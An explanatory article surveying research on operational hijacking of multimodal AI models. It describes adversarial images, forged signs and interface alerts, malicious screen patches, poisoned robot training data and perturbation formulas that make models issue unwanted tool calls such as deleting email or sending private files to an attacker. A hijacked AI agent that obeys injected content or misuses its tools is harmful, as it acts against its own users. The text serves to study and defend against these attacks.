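# Operational hijacking of multimodal models: how deceived perception leads to harmful actions

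## What operational hijacking means and how a model comes to control actions

Operational hijacking is an attack that makes a multimodal AI model take or order a harmful action in the real systems it can reach. Multimodal models take in more than one kind of input, such as text, images and sound. The same misreading of an image can have different consequences depending on what the model controls. If a model that writes captions mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, whoever reads the caption can correct it. When a model driving a car makes that mistake, the car goes through the junction without stopping.

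Developers now connect models to mailboxes, browsers, desktop computers, drones, robot arms and cars. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes the change as a move from passive captioning to an action plan, a sequence of tools that software runs in order. An agent is a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a task, observing the result of each. If an agent misreads an input, it may act on the error before anyone reads its output.

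### The definition and its neighbours

Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) defined operational hijacking in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, a survey of attacks on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. They sorted attacks by the attacker's goal. A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its safeguards would block, such as advice on poisoning someone. A camouflage attack gets it to produce something incorrect. An exploitation attack makes it waste time and energy on each answer, for instance by delaying when it stops writing.

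Camouflage attacks come in two forms. Perceptual deception makes a model misread its input, so that it mislabels an object or captions an image wrongly. Operational hijacking "disrupts the model's integration with real-world contexts, prompting harmful actions or decisions". Dai and colleagues call it an advanced version of perceptual deception, because a successful hijacking often depends on deceiving the model's perception. Their two examples are an altered image that makes a model misuse its tools and a planted trigger that makes a driving model accelerate when it should stop. These are the only operational hijackings among the nine camouflage attacks in their table of representative work.

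A jailbroken model answers a question it should have refused, whereas a camouflage attack produces output that does not fit the situation at all. When the output is an action, a hijacked model may therefore cause harm without doing anything its makers forbade. Deleting a calendar entry, for example, is a routine operation that is harmful only because the user never asked for it, so training a model to refuse forbidden requests probably gives little protection. Jailbreakers usually type the request themselves, but in an operational hijacking the user is typically innocent and often the victim.

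Exploitation attacks are easy to tell apart from hijacking when the target is a chatbot, where a slow answer wastes money and frustrates users. The distinction is less clear when the target is a moving machine. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that when a robot has milliseconds to respond, safety checks can add enough delay to make a correct decision useless. An attacker who added that much delay would also make the decision useless.

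Perceptual deception is a common route to operational hijacking, but hijacking can also happen without it. In visual prompt injection, the attacker places readable text or interface elements where the model will see them, and the model reads them correctly but treats them as instructions. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, drew text onto images to replace the user's task with one of their own, and succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4V in 15.8% of trials. The attack worked only on models that were good at recognising characters and following instructions, so a model that read less accurately would have been harder to redirect.

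### From sensor to action

Five parts lie between the stop sign and the brakes: a sensor, an encoder, a language model, an output, and the software or controller that executes the output. The sensor is a camera or microphone, or on a computer, a screenshot. Some robots also use readings of their own joint positions. Published attacks mostly target camera input. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio.

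The encoder turns the sensor's data into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of the input. An image encoder typically produces one list for each small patch of the picture. According to Li and colleagues, most robot models inherit an encoder already trained on large collections of captioned images, which developers freeze or adjust only lightly. The robot models also inherit the encoder's weaknesses. Jain and colleagues explain that an image altered to fool the original encoder can also fool the larger system built around it.

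An adapter converts the embeddings into a form the language model accepts, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the task text. Later components work with the embeddings, not the pixels, so if the encoder represents a stop sign as something like a speed limit sign, they cannot check that against the original image.

The language model's next output depends on the system it serves. In the simplest case, it is a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names an operation for ordinary software to run, such as sending an email or deleting a calendar entry, and gives its details. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything itself; the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation it requests. OpenAI describes the same arrangement for its models.

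A computer-use agent reads the screen and operates software by clicking, typing or giving commands. To click, it can output the position as coordinates. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a user asks for a picture of a cat to be saved to the desktop, and the model responds with a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The developer's application then performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. Google's models give click positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the developer's code rescales to the real screen. Coordinates don't identify what is being clicked, so the program that executes the click has little to distinguish a cancel button from a delete button. Google's current models attach a short statement of intent to each action, but the same model chooses the click and writes the statement.

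Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written task and produce motor commands for a robot. Li and colleagues describe several designs. Some VLAs divide each range of movement into numbered bins and output the bin numbers as though they were words. Others produce continuous values, such as the speed of a gripper or the torque on a joint. A driving model may instead predict the path the car should follow over the next few seconds.

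Many VLAs also predict a chunk of several future movements from a single image, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the model processes another image. Li and colleagues call this interval a blind spot because the model can't use new images to correct the movement until it ends. Computer-use agents can group actions in a similar way. Anthropic's model, for example, can return a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot as one batch. Because a batch can contain a whole multistep action, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm important actions to ask for confirmation before each step.

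The program or controller at the end of the chain usually has no view of the scene. It checks the form of the output and carries it out, unless the developer has added a further check. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, put the whole arrangement into three equations:

yₜ = M(Iₜ, b, hₜ)

aₜ = P(yₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ)

At step *t*, the model M takes the screenshot I, the user's task b and the history h, and produces an output y. A parser P searches y for a valid command and converts it into an action a. T describes how the action changes the computer's state E, which the next screenshot captures. This loop repeats, so a false sign or altered image that stays in view affects the model at every step. A wrong action also changes the model's next input.

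### Other names for the attack

"Operational hijacking" is not a standard term. Jain and colleagues use the terms "control hijacking" and "instruction hijacking". Their corresponding category, control and injection attacks, covers any attack that changes which instructions a model prioritizes, how it executes them or which action it selects. It includes 14 of their 65 studies. It is broader than Dai and colleagues' category because it includes attacks that change only the text of an answer.

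Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) use the term "command hijacking" in *CHAI*. They study vehicles and drones in which a VLM writes a short decision in words and a control system acts on it. They call the stage where the VLM writes this decision, between perception and control, the command layer. An attacker targets it by showing the camera a readable sign. Older attacks target perception itself, for example by using dirt patterns on a road to mislead a lane detector.

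Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced visual semantic hijacking for software agents in *MMA-SafetyBench*. In this attack, a deceptive but meaningful interface element, such as a forged system alert, draws the agent away from the task its user authorised. They separate trusted instructions, which come from the user and the developer, from everything the agent observes while it works, which they treat as potentially hostile. This rule is harder to apply on roads, because a stop sign is also something the model observes. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* points out that such signs and warning labels carry real authority over what a machine should do. A car that ignored all writing in its surroundings would be safe from false signs but would break the law by ignoring real ones.

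These names all describe attacks in which the user asks for something harmless and the model, while doing it, takes in content from an attacker that determines what the system does next. The names differ on whether the model has to misperceive that content. A forged alert works when the model reads it correctly, while an altered photograph may work because the model misreads it.

The word "hijack" in a paper's title does not mean that the attack caused physical movement. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for images that control a VLM's behaviour at run time, but the four behaviours tested were all textual, including leaking information from the conversation and overriding safety training. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), a hijacked model ignores the user's question and answers a different one. *Attention Hijacking*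 (2026) covers jailbreaks, false descriptions and needlessly long answers. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) applies the term to robots, describing "visual proprioception hijacking", in which a robot's model mistakes a printed patch for the robot's own arm.

### Access, closed-loop tests and success rates

Attack studies differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know about the model. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs, so according to Dai and colleagues, they must either query the model repeatedly, adjusting the input each time, or develop the attack on a substitute model and transfer it. A grey-box attacker knows some components, such as a publicly available image encoder inside an otherwise closed product. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues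 tabulated, 36 are black-box, 16 are white-box, four are grey-box, and nine mix several levels. White-box results roughly show the worst case, while black-box results are usually closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial system.

"Black-box" means only that the attacker doesn't know the model's internals. The black-box attacker in the study by Burbano and colleagues still knows the vehicle's task and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Cui and colleagues had a record of how each task unfolded when they chose where to insert a forged alert. A stranger at the roadside or the owner of a malicious web page would often know less.

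A second difference is whether the model's actions have consequences within the test. In an open-loop test of a driving system, as *AD²* (2026) defines it, researchers feed the system recorded sensor data and compare its predicted path with an expert's. The system's predictions don't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions take effect, normally in a simulator, and change what it sees next. *BLUE* (2026) gives the main reason to prefer closed-loop tests, which is that open-loop tests don't reveal errors that would build on one another during a real drive.

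*DriveHierarchy* (2026) measures the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance by ranking VLMs on both, though it tests driving ability, not attacks. The rank correlation with closed-loop driving, where 1 would mean identical order, was 0.66 for basic grounding in the scene, 0.60 for integrating the scene as a whole and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. Open-loop scores are therefore some evidence of driving ability, but a model that reasons well about recorded scenes can still drive badly.

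Most studies report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials that meet the study's own definition of success. Dai and colleagues call the inconsistency of these definitions a main weakness of the field, and the definition can change even within one study. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled the written instructions to a driving VLA with typing errors and similar noise. In their open-loop test, the attacker had several tries at each scene and needed only one to succeed. In the closed loop, each step got a single random corruption, and success required the behaviour to stray further than in a normal drive, on average, over a sustained stretch. Attacks on the model's stated reasoning reached 89% in the open-loop test and 62% in the closed loop. Because the two tests count success differently, the gap between these figures does not measure how much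 safer the closed loop is.

Cui and colleagues count an attack on web, desktop and mobile screens as successful when the model's predicted click lands inside the forged element. They do not execute the click. A model that follows the alert but misses the button by a few pixels therefore counts as having resisted, so they also report a broader rate that adds cases where the model accepted the false instruction or dropped its task. For Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42.6% and the broader rate was 79.0%. An ASR based on click location can understate how often an attack affects a model, and it does not measure whether damage would have followed.

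Liu and colleagues placed a computed image patch on web pages that computer-use agents visited during harmless tasks, and checked whether the agents ran a damaging command. Across 600 cases, they report that the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5%, that the parser accepted it as the intended action in 47.0%, and that files, settings or services on the machine changed as the attacker wanted in 20.3%. Counting only the model's text would have given a success rate about four times the rate of real effects.

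## How a false perception becomes a harmful action

Suppose a warehouse uses a driverless cart to move pallets. Every half second, a VLM receives a picture from the cart's camera and outputs "continue", "slow down" or "stop". A motor controller carries out the command without checking the picture. A person steps into the aisle, so the correct command is "stop". An attacker wants the model to output "continue" instead. The attacker can't tamper with the model or its standing instructions, but can change what the camera captures.

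An attacker can cause that command in three ways: by making the model misinterpret the scene, by getting it to follow instructions from someone with no right to give them, or by steering its output directly with a computed pattern. Each makes a different part of the decision fail.

### Three routes to the same wrong command

On the false-belief route, the model is wrong about what is in front of the cart. The attacker might alter the view so that the model misidentifies the person as a stack of boxes beside the aisle. Driving on is then a reasonable decision, because a cart should drive past boxes. The model would stop if it recognised the person.

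*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "illusioning" for attacks that give an agent a false perception. In tests on working copies of shopping, classified-advert and forum sites, an attacker tries to make a web agent believe that a product has a different colour, price or material. The deceived agent can then pick the wrong product while faithfully following the user's instructions. The paper contrasts this with "goal misdirection", where the agent adopts a goal of the attacker's, such as posting a comment.

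An attacker can also exploit misplaced authority by posting on a shelf a notice that tells vehicles to keep moving through the aisle. The model detects the person and reads the notice correctly, but it treats the notice as an order from the warehouse and ranks it above the rule to stop for people. The failure is in deciding who may give orders, which a sharper camera would not fix.

Judging whether to follow a sign is difficult because a sign carries no reliable record of who put it up. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* points out that a model's vision system processes genuine and forged signs in the same way, as pixels. It calls following a hostile sign a fail-open error and ignoring a genuine one a fail-closed error, and either can hurt someone.

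In direct steering, the attacker prints a computed pattern on a pallet's wrapping. The pattern shifts the model's internal representation of the picture until "continue" scores higher than "stop". The failure lies in the step from the representation to the command, so the model need not mistake the person for anything else and might still mention the person if asked to describe the picture.

The same paper tested a digital version of direct steering. With full access to one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers computed faint noise that made the attacker's chosen plan more likely. The noise didn't have to cause any particular misreading of the scene. It moved the model's plan towards the attacker's misleading goal in 94% of cases, compared with under 3% for random noise. The same kind of noise succeeded in about 1% of cases on GPT-4o, and the best variant reached 14% on another open model.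 Noise spread over a whole image is also hard to produce in front of a physical camera. The 94% rate is therefore closer to a worst case for the cart than to a forecast.

It is hard to prove that a computed pattern creates no coherent false belief. *VLA-Hijack* reports that its patches contain shapes resembling robot arms, with joints, metallic surfaces and grippers, and describes the result as a "phantom embodiment". If the robot's model mistakes the patch for the robot's own arm, the pattern works through a specific false belief about where the arm is. However, a resemblance that people can see is only indirect evidence of what the model represents.

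An attack can also use more than one route. Some web agents rely on a separate captioning model to describe images. Wu and colleagues altered a product image so that the captioner produced the attacker's chosen text, which the main model then read as part of the page. When that text contained an instruction, the attack relied on both the captioner misperceiving the image and the main model placing too much trust in a caption it had read correctly.

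### Signal, noise and permission

*SoK*, a survey of threats to multimodal models by Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), offers a way to locate these failures by following information through six flows. Three cover how a model makes predictions, learns from data and leaks training data through its outputs. The other three connect an agent to its applications, to other agents and to its memory. For the cart, the relevant flows are prediction, which turns a picture into an output, and action, which turns the output into movement.

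They then borrow a formula from communications engineering, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information a noisy channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

In this adaptation, S is the signal, the task-relevant content that a model can extract from its input. N is noise, including adversarial perturbations. B, originally the channel's bandwidth, becomes the "authorized information pathway", roughly the range of actions and data flows that the system permits. C is the resulting capacity.

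An altered view that hides the person and a computed pattern both weaken the signal or add noise. Prompt injection mainly exploits B. In one paper's example, a hotel website contains hidden instructions to email a user's card details to the attacker. According to the paper, this "does not confuse the model's perception". The agent reads the page correctly, then misuses an email tool it has permission to use.

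Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, argue that tools magnify small errors in following instructions, because an agent acts with its user's privileges. A caption-writing model that obeyed the hotel page would produce a strange caption, while an agent with an email tool could send the card details.

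Sun and colleagues also use the formula to describe an attacker's capacity to cause harm, with S/N now standing for the strength of the attack. If S/N is 1,023, the logarithm is 10. Halving S/N lowers the logarithm to about 9, which reduces the capacity by only about a tenth. Halving B cuts the capacity in half, and setting B to zero removes it however strong the attack is. They conclude that restricting what a system may do limits harm more dependably than cleaning up its inputs.

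The formula is an analogy, and the conclusion follows largely from where it places B. Nobody has measured the cart's "permission" and "signal" on scales where halving one is comparable to halving the other. The categories also overlap. Sun and colleagues treat harmful text embedded in an image as signal distortion and injected instructions as permission abuse, but the notice on the shelf is both. Still, the analysis separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model understood its input, and whether the system should have let that input lead to that action. Restricting permissions helps most when the system never needs the harmful action. For example, an assistant that summarises web pages can work without access to email. Restrictions are less useful for the cart because it has to be able to continue.

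### Does hijacking depend on deceiving perception?

Dai and colleagues write that successful hijacking "often necessitates underlying perceptual deception strategies". There are good reasons to expect this. A deployed model has no access to the world apart from its inputs. Li and colleagues write a robot's policy, the rule that selects its actions, as a probability distribution:

π(aₜ | v₁…ₜ, s₁…ₜ, l)

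Each action the robot takes depends on the camera images so far, readings of its own state, such as its joint positions, and the written task. An attacker who cannot change the task or the model can influence the action only through the images and state readings. Xu and colleagues note that false evidence can redirect an agent even when it contains no instruction, because the agent plans sensibly for a fabricated situation.

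A second reason is that instructions and data usually reach the language model in one sequence, which combines the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page. Xu and colleagues call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse", meaning that the model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell which parts of the sequence have authority. Anyone who can add to the agent's observations can therefore try to give it orders.

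Early errors also affect later steps, so a brief deception may have effects long after the misleading image has gone. If the cart misjudges the person's distance and speeds up, it takes its next picture from a position that a cart that had judged the distance correctly would not have reached. Its training may contain few examples of recovering from there. In a software agent, a mistaken conclusion can remain in the history that the model reads before each new decision. Xu and colleagues add that asking an agent to reflect on its own work can entrench an early mistake.

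These arguments support a weaker claim than the survey's, that an attacker will often need to *manipulate* an observation. Manipulating an observation doesn't always make the model *misperceive* it. The notice on the shelf, for example, is a manipulated observation that the model perceives correctly.

Neither of the survey's two examples of operational hijacking clearly involves a false perception. In the driving example, the planted trigger is a real red balloon held by a pedestrian, and the attack works only if the model detects it. In the tool-misuse example, the altered image seems to steer the model directly more than it creates a false belief. Both examples support the claim that deceived perception leads to harmful actions only if "perceptual deception" covers any visual input that leads to a wrong output. The survey's definition allows this because it includes misleading a model's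 "cognitive functions" as well as its sensory ones, but the survey's own examples of perceptual deception are plain misreadings.

A user can also simply tell a robot to do something dangerous, without deceiving its vision. Li and colleagues describe two such attacks, RoboPAIR and BadRobot, in which the attacker uses carefully worded requests to get past a robot's safeguards. BadRobot showed that a model can be almost certain to refuse in words while still giving unsafe movements enough probability for the robot to carry them out. These attacks show that harmful action doesn't require deception, but they are weaker evidence about hijacking because the person giving the order is the attacker. By the survey's own classification, they are closer to jailbreaks.

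Text that arrives through a tool is a clearer counterexample. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked a text-based agent to summarise web pages, some of which contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The user's request was innocent and no image was involved, yet the agent sent the file in some trials. The same kind of attack would work equally well on a multimodal agent that reads web pages as text.

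Attacks through a robot's joint readings are harder to classify. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, poisoned the training data of five robot models so that a particular starting position of the arm makes the task fail. They report success rates above 90% in tests with a real arm. The attacker, perhaps a maintenance technician, adds no object or pattern to the scene, but the joint readings are accurate because the arm really is in that position. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) comes closer to a false reading. Its attack feeds the model the same altered joint state at every step of a poisoned episode, "irrespective of the robot's actual joint configuration". This attack bypasses the camera, but a false joint reading is still a false observation, so it shows only that the deception need not be visual. Both attacks depend on corrupted training data.

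"Necessitates" is therefore too strong if perceptual deception means misreading a scene. "Often" may be right, but the survey's two examples cannot show how often. The evidence better supports the claim that an outsider who cannot alter the model or the user's request must attack through something the model observes, whether or not the model perceives it correctly.

### Whether misplaced authority is a perceptual error

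The answer also depends on whether mistaking a stranger's text for an order counts as misperception. Sun and colleagues say it doesn't, since the agent reads the text accurately. Ye and colleagues argue it does, because the model misperceives who is speaking.

Language models receive text with labels that mark its source, such as the user or a tool. Ye and colleagues built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to measure which source the model assigned to each piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages under different labels, so that only the label could distinguish one source from another. They then gave four open models text written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output. The style overrode the label, and the probes identified the user as the source with an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model.

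This internal confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the hidden command scored lowest on the probes' measure of similarity to user text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The command stayed the same while the surrounding text varied. This is good evidence that the model often misidentifies the source of the command, rather than merely identifying it as someone other than the user and following the command anyway.

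The result applies only partly to the cart. Ye and colleagues tested text for which a correct label was available, but the model failed to use it. A notice on a shelf has no such label. The manager and the attacker could print identical notices, so the model couldn't tell from the image who had put one up. It would need other information, such as a list of authorised signs. A model can also identify an instruction as dangerous and still follow it, as one robot car did with a sign.

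It seems most useful to reserve "perceptual deception" for errors about what is in the input and to treat errors about authority separately, because better vision affects them differently. A cart that recognises people more reliably is harder to fool with a disguise, but one that reads more reliably may be easier to redirect with a notice. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* found that as models' perception improved, they responded more to both helpful and misleading signs.

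### Why deception often stops short of hijacking

When one component of an agent is deceived, later components may not pass on its error. Wu and colleagues measured how far an attack travels by modeling the agent as a graph, with components as nodes and their outputs as edges. An output counts as adversarial if a later component that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal. An edge's weight is the fraction of runs in which its output is adversarial. For example, if 80% of captions are adversarial and the main model follows half of those, the weight falls from 0.8 before the main model to 0.4 after it.

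In tests, 92% of captions from the attacked captioner contained the attacker's text, but the agent achieved the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks. About two-thirds of the successful deceptions therefore did not lead to the action the attacker wanted. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them were adversarial and 19% of the attacks succeeded.

Conflicting evidence is one probable reason for the larger loss with the separate captioner. The researchers had designed the image to fool that captioner, but GPT-4o could also see the screenshot, where the product would still have looked normal. A simulated test by Wu and colleagues supports this explanation. When a small altered image appeared on a large screen, adding text that described the original image reduced the attack's success rate from 29% to 13%. With a larger image on the same screen, adding such text reduced the rate only from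 40% to 33%.

An additional component can catch an error unless the attacker has deceived it too. When Wu and colleagues added an evaluator that reviewed the agent's work and could order a second attempt, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When the evaluator also received the false captions, the rate rose to 36%, because the evaluator approved more of the actions the attacker wanted and rejected some correct ones.

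Models also ignore much of what they read. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, most models detected more than 80% of the text placed in images, but few changed their plans in response. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions and 3.7% of the helpful ones. GPT-4o followed 8% of the misleading instructions and 65% of the helpful ones. GPT-5's resistance is therefore poor evidence that it can tell misleading instructions from helpful ones. On the cart, it might ignore the attacker's notice and then drive into an aisle that a genuine notice had marked as closed.

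An attacker can also have to deceive the model several times in a row. Suppose the person is ten metres ahead, the cart moves one metre between decisions, and it needs slightly more than two metres to stop. The model has eight chances to order a stop in time. If the deception worked 90% of the time, independently at each decision, it would work all eight times in only 43% of runs. At 50% per decision, the figure would be 0.4%. Real errors are not independent, since a pattern that fools the model in one picture will often fool it in the next, so the 43% could in practice be much closer to 90%. And if the model chose eight movements from a single picture, as many robot models do, the attacker would need to deceive it only once.

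Even a successful deception may not produce the action the attacker wanted. Li and colleagues describe FreezeVLA, an attack in which altered images make a robot stop responding to instructions. That could be dangerous during surgery, but a frozen cart would stop short of the person. A wrong command can also fail at the last step, as many did in the tests by Liu and colleagues. On the cart, a separate distance sensor might cut the motor regardless of the model's command.

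## Altered images and sounds that trigger unwanted tool calls

Direct steering relies on an adversarial perturbation, a small, computed change to an input that people hardly notice but that alters the model's output. Researchers first studied these perturbations in image classifiers, where they caused wrong labels. When a model can call tools, an attacker can try to make it issue a specific command instead.

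### Making a chosen output likely

To a model, a picture is a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, which makes 150,528 numbers. Call the image x, the user's text c and the output the attacker wants y\*. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

minimise −log P(y\* | c, x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

P is the probability the model gives to an output, and its negative logarithm shrinks as P grows. The size limit ε keeps the picture looking normal. If ε is 8, no colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. The model does not change.

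A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the rate gᵢ at which the log-probability of y\* rises as each colour value increases. For small changes δᵢ, the total gain is roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, so the attacker maximises it within the size limit by moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the log-probability. Each value contributes very little, but the contributions from all 150,528 values add up. Because the gradient shifts as the picture changes, attackers change the picture in small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

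Text is harder to alter this way because an attacker can only swap one word for another, and the gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly. The result is often visible gibberish. Bailey and colleagues compared image and text attacks on LLaVA, an open VLM. Images with pixel changes limited to 8 made the model produce an exact sentence in 99% of trials, against 13.5% for 32 computed tokens of text. The gap was much smaller for jailbreaks, which don't require exact wording, at 92% against 82%. They tested only one text method, from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how well text attacks could work.

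Exact wording matters because software rejects a garbled tool call. A model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the whole output is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a call has 20 tokens and each has a 90% probability, the model writes the whole call correctly only 12% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so 82% of the time.

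### From a wrong answer to an act

The software that runs a tool call often hides the call's text from the user, so an unwanted call, unlike a wrong caption, can take effect without appearing in the conversation.

In an early test from 2023, Bailey and colleagues imagined a personal assistant with access to email. They computed images that made LLaVA copy the user's message into a call that would email it to the attacker. This worked in 96% of trials when changes to the image had a size limit of 32, in 80% with a limit of 4 and never with a limit of 2. When the attacker controlled only a fixed square covering 7% of the picture, the model still produced a fixed sentence in 95% of trials but leaked the message in only 4%. Leaking is harder because the call has to include whatever the user wrote. The researchers checked the model's text and sent no emails.

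In the same year, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, attacked LLaMA Adapter, another open model. Their attacker has full access to the model's weights and controls one image, which an innocent user might find on social media and show to an assistant. To avoid suspicion, the attacker wants the model to write a normal reply, y, followed by the tool call, t. The quantity to minimise therefore has three terms:

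−log P(t | y, c, x + δ) − λ₁ log P(y | c, x + δ) + λ₂‖δ‖

The first term favours the tool call and the second an ordinary reply. The third penalises visible changes to the image and replaces the fixed limit ε. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. An attacker can't know what the user will ask, so Fu and colleagues minimised the average loss over many different questions.

The paper's abstract mentions deleting calendar events, leaking private conversations and booking hotels as possible harms, but the five calls measured were somewhat different. This table shows how often the model wrote the exact intended call when answering new questions, with the range across three images.

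| Intended tool call | Questions about the image | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send a short email | 92–100% | 58–69% |
| Send a longer email with a link | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a trip | 0–44% | 0–9% |
| Leak the conversation through a web address | 0–10% | 0–8% |

The abstract's figure of about 98% therefore describes the easier calls under good conditions. The harder calls were booking a trip, which required a long, rigidly formatted request, and leaking the conversation, which required the model to copy and re-encode what the user had written. Even these rates are the best of three attempts for each image and call, because attempts that differed only in their random starting point ranged from almost perfect to complete failure. An attacker could also keep the best of several attempts, but a typical attempt would do worse.

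A tool call can still run if it doesn't match the attacker's exact wording. With one altered image, the model answered 86% of questions about the image with a correctly formatted email call, but it never produced the exact email the attacker wanted. Software would have accepted those calls and sent the wrong message.

The altered images scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Fu and colleagues treat 0.9 as the point above which people typically see no difference, and a few images fell below that. Human judges found 37% of the replies about the image natural and reasonable, compared with 48% without the attack. For replies to other questions, the figures were 77% and 86%. GPT-4 was better at noticing a difference. When given one attacked reply and three normal ones for questions about the image, it picked the attacked one 83% of the time, against 25% for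 guessing. A user who sees only one reply has nothing to compare it with, so the human ratings are probably the better guide to whether a victim would notice.

### Images on an agent's screen

A computer-use agent receives an altered image as part of a screenshot. Other software may resize the screenshot and draw numbered boxes over it to mark what the agent can click. The attack has to work despite these changes and the thousands of tokens of instructions and screen descriptions in the agent's input.

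In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested "malicious image patches" on agents built with the open Llama 3.2 Vision models. The attacker controlled about a seventh of the screen, through a desktop background or a picture in a social media post. One kind of patch was designed to make the agent exhaust the computer's memory, and another to make it open a website the attacker chose. An attack counted as successful when the model's output exactly matched the attacker's program.

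A patch computed for a single request and screenshot worked every time on that pair and never on a different screenshot. Patches computed for many requests and screenshots at once also worked on new ones. They succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and in 75% to 90% of trials when it sampled with ordinary randomness. With a different program marking the clickable items, success rates ranged from 24% to 98%. When the agent first had to open a browser and find the social media site, success rates on new screenshots ranged from 38% to 67%.

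An output that matches the attacker's target changes the machine only if the rest of the system carries it out. Liu and colleagues tried to make agents copy a private login key, delete a folder or stop a network service, among other things, and only 20.3% of their cases ended in the intended change to the machine. In some successful runs, the agent ran the attacker's command and then went back to the user's task, so the user could have received the expected result. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because every user task already required the agent to open a terminal, the window where commands run. An attack on an agent that was only booking a hotel would also have had to make it open a terminal.

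Shopping agents are an easier target for attackers. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls one product thumbnail or profile photo and wants the agent to select that item. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the action the attacker intended. The strongest earlier attack they tested succeeded in 17.4% of cases.

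The earlier attacks often failed because a page's items can load in a different order. An agent's software numbers the items and the model answers with a number, so when the order changes, the same number points to a different product. Han and colleagues computed images that worked across varied layouts and accounted for how the software turns the model's answer into a click. The images' average success rate was 91.9% over 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site.

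The difference between 91.9% and the 20.3% in the tests by Liu and colleagues probably has a lot to do with the action the attacker wants. A shopping agent is going to click on a product anyway, so the attacker only has to change which one. Running a damaging command requires several steps unrelated to the user's request. In both studies, the attacker had full access to the model while computing the image.

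### One pattern for several decisions

A perturbation normally pushes the model towards one output, whatever else is in the picture. This limits its use against a moving vehicle, because which command is harmful depends on the situation. In *Semantic Router*, first released in November 2025, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a single pattern that produces different wrong outputs for different scenes, such as "accelerate" at a red light and another dangerous command at a junction. The pattern was a thin border around the image or a patch in each corner. It targeted models that process each video frame with no memory of earlier ones.

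They explain how this is possible with an approximation. Let φ be the image encoder. Then

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(δ) + Jx

where J describes how the encoder's output changes near δ. The first term is the same for every scene and moves all the altered images into one distant region of the embedding space. The second term depends on the scene and separates the images again within that region, where the attacker has arranged for different directions to lead to different outputs. In tests on LLaVA, the altered images did cluster far from the originals. The pattern on a black background landed in the middle of the cluster, and different kinds of scenes formed separate groups around it.

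The approximation is rough because it treats the whole photograph as a small change to the pattern. A related but more certain limit is how far apart an encoder can place the embeddings of two images that differ by a given amount. If two scenes look almost alike but the attacker's chosen outputs for them need very different embeddings, no single pattern can produce both outputs. This makes it hard to get such different outputs from consecutive frames of a car's camera.

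On Qwen2.5-VL, one frame-shaped pattern produced the wrong answer the attacker intended for 93% of new images with two possible targets, 77% with three, 61% with four, 66% with five and 31% with nine. On still images from real videos, the average success rate across three models was 62% for driving scenes with five targets and 72% for robot scenes with two. The driving result is based on little data. One of the models gave the attacker's answer for every image used to compute the pattern but for only 61% of new ones.

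The researchers added the pattern digitally and asked general-purpose models to describe the image. No vehicle or robot moved. The study shows that a fixed pattern can encode several conditional commands, which makes models that decide frame by frame a more attractive target. It doesn't show that the pattern would still work if the light or viewing angle changed.

### Sounds that call tools

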